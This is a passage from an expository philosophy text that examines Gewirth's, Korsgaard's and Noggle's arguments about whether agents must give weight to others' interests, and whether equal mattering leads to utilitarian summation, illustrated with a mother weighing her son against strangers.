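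Hare also accepted that logic can't force anyone to make moral judgements, so the argument doesn't apply to a person who never says what anybody ought to do.

Universality alone doesn't establish even the weakest conclusion. An egoist can accept the universal rule that everyone ought to pursue their own happiness and still give no weight to other people's. Concern for others comes entirely from the argument's other steps. If we accept all of them, the argument establishes that we should give everyone equal concern, and then that we should add up the strength of people's preferences, which may differ from their welfare.

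### What agents need in order to act

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find something that every agent must value, whatever else it wants. Someone who wants to grow roses and someone who wants to rob a bank both need the freedom to act and enough health and security to carry out their plans. He argued, in outline, as follows.

1. I act for purposes that I regard as worth achieving.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being.
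3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them away.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

The usual objection is to step 4. If my freedom is necessary to me, the same reasoning shows that yours is necessary to you, but not that yours is necessary to me or that I have any reason to protect it. Two chess players each need to keep their own king safe, and each knows that the other's need is just as great, but neither has a reason to defend the other's king.

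Gewirth argued that if I don't claim a right to my freedom, I have to accept that other people are permitted to take it away, which contradicts my belief that I must have it. But a chess player can agree that her opponent does nothing wrong by attacking her king, and still intend to stop him, without contradicting herself. An egoist can likewise want everybody to leave him alone, and resist them if they don't, without believing that they have a duty to leave him alone.

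If the argument worked, it would give every agent the same rights, so it would establish a kind of equality as well as some concern for others. It would not establish that everyone's utility should be added up, because a right to freedom normally holds even when others would gain more from taking that freedom away than its holder would lose. This gives Gewirth's followers a reason to oppose utilitarianism.

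The philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the reasons an agent finds in her own life. Her argument is easier to apply to the mother.

1. A person's reasons come from how she sees herself, for example as a mother, a teacher or a friend.
2. If she asks why any of these roles should give her reasons, the answer is that she is a human being, who needs some such view of herself in order to act at all.
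3. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
4. Reasons are public. If my humanity is a source of reasons, it is a source of reasons for you, and yours is for me.
5. So each of us must value everyone's humanity.

Without step 4, the argument faces the same objection as Gewirth's, because valuing my own humanity is different from valuing yours. Korsgaard defends the step by comparing reasons with the meanings of words, which can't be entirely private. If you tell me to stop hurting you, I can't hear your words as mere noise, and she thinks this means I already treat them as giving me a reason.

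The partial agent can agree that reasons are public in the sense that other people can understand them. A chess player understands why her opponent moves his knight, but his reason for moving it isn't a reason for her to help him. Korsgaard's argument also requires that understanding someone's reason includes sharing it. Many of us find it hard to ignore a person who is begging us to stop, but that may be due to sympathy, which the argument was not supposed to rely on.

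Korsgaard's conclusion would require some concern for every human being and give everyone the same basic standing. It wouldn't require the mother to add up welfare, and it might support her sending her son, since on this account being a mother is one of the roles that give her reasons.

### From "each person matters" to maximising

Some people see no need to argue with the egoist because they already believe that other people matter. Noggle examines a short argument that seems to lead from this belief to utilitarianism. He finds versions or hints of it in Sidgwick, Hare, Nagel and Parfit, among others.

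1. Other people matter in themselves, as I do.
2. Each person matters as much as any other.
3. So everyone's equally strong needs and interests matter equally.
4. So the best action is the one that does the most to satisfy all those needs and interests taken together.
5. It is irrational to choose a worse action over a better one.
6. So each of us ought always to do what is best for everyone in total.

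The argument reaches all three conclusions: some concern in step 1, equal concern in step 3 and summation in step 4. It is persuasive because each step seems small.

One response is to let people give their own interests extra weight at the end of the argument, such as the tenfold weight in Schefflerian utilitarianism. Noggle tests this with his own former passion for running, which cost about $100 a year. That money could have cured about 50 cases of trachoma, a disease that can cause blindness. Even if he had cared about running half as much as most people care about their sight, the money would have done 100 times as much good if spent on medicine. A tenfold weight would still have required him to stop running. A weight of more than 100 would have let him continue, but it would also have let him ignore anybody whose needs were less than 100 times as great as his own. Noggle concludes that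 we should object to an earlier step in the argument.

He objects to how it understands step 2. Two lakes are equally warm if they contain the same amount of warmth, but two road signs are equally square simply because each is square. If mattering is like squareness, everyone can matter equally without there being a quantity of mattering that turns needs of a given strength into reasons of a given strength. We would then have no ground for moving to step 3.

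Noggle, drawing on Kant, suggests that we can also recognise that people matter by adding them to the things we care about for their own sake. Someone may have several of these ends, such as her children, her friends and her painting. She can spend most of her time on one without giving up the others, but she would not deliberately wreck one just to get more of another. In the same way, the mother can treat the girl as an end and still spend her money on her son, but she may not harm the girl to benefit him, except perhaps in tragic circumstances.

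This still sets some limits. A person who would never help a stranger doesn't have strangers among her ends. If she routinely refuses to save others from great harm when it would take little sacrifice, Noggle thinks we can fairly ask her, "if not now, then when?" He also condemns spending money on things that even the spender considers trivial when it could relieve serious need. The mother with a weight of 0.1 passes the basic test, because she will give up 1 unit whenever a stranger would gain more than 10.

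A utilitarian may ask Noggle why we shouldn't be completely impartial, since anyone who cares about other people at all has already decided that extreme partiality is wrong. Noggle replies that needing some of a thing for a purpose doesn't mean we should have as much of it as possible. Soup needs some salt, but that doesn't make the saltiest soup the best. If the purpose of morality is to recognise that each person matters, we need only as much impartiality as that takes.

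Noggle also considers the objection that his agent must be maximising something. We could watch how she divides her time and money among her ends, work out how she trades them off against each other, and construct a utility function. He agrees, but says the function would only describe her decisions and she couldn't use it to make them. This fits the descriptive use of a utility function. Even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't help a utilitarian much, since the function might give her son ten times the weight of a stranger.

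The ban on harming people is harder to represent. Without exceptions, it would violate continuity, as an absolute ban on lying does. Noggle's exception for tragic circumstances avoids the problem, but a coherent agent then has to assign a number to how bad deliberate harm is, the kind of number he hoped to avoid.

Noggle may also give people too much freedom in choosing whom to help. Suppose the mother's son doesn't need a place, and for the same price she can send either one child or five others, all strangers to her, who would each gain 6 units. Noggle lets her decide how to divide her resources among her ends, so he seems to allow her to send the one. Most people would think she should send the five.

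A partial agent who gives every stranger a weight of 0.1 gets this result too, because the one child's gain counts as 0.6 and the five children's gains as 3. If her son did need the place, his 4 units would still outweigh the five children's 3. She can therefore add up strangers' welfare, and care about every stranger equally, while giving each of them less weight than her son.
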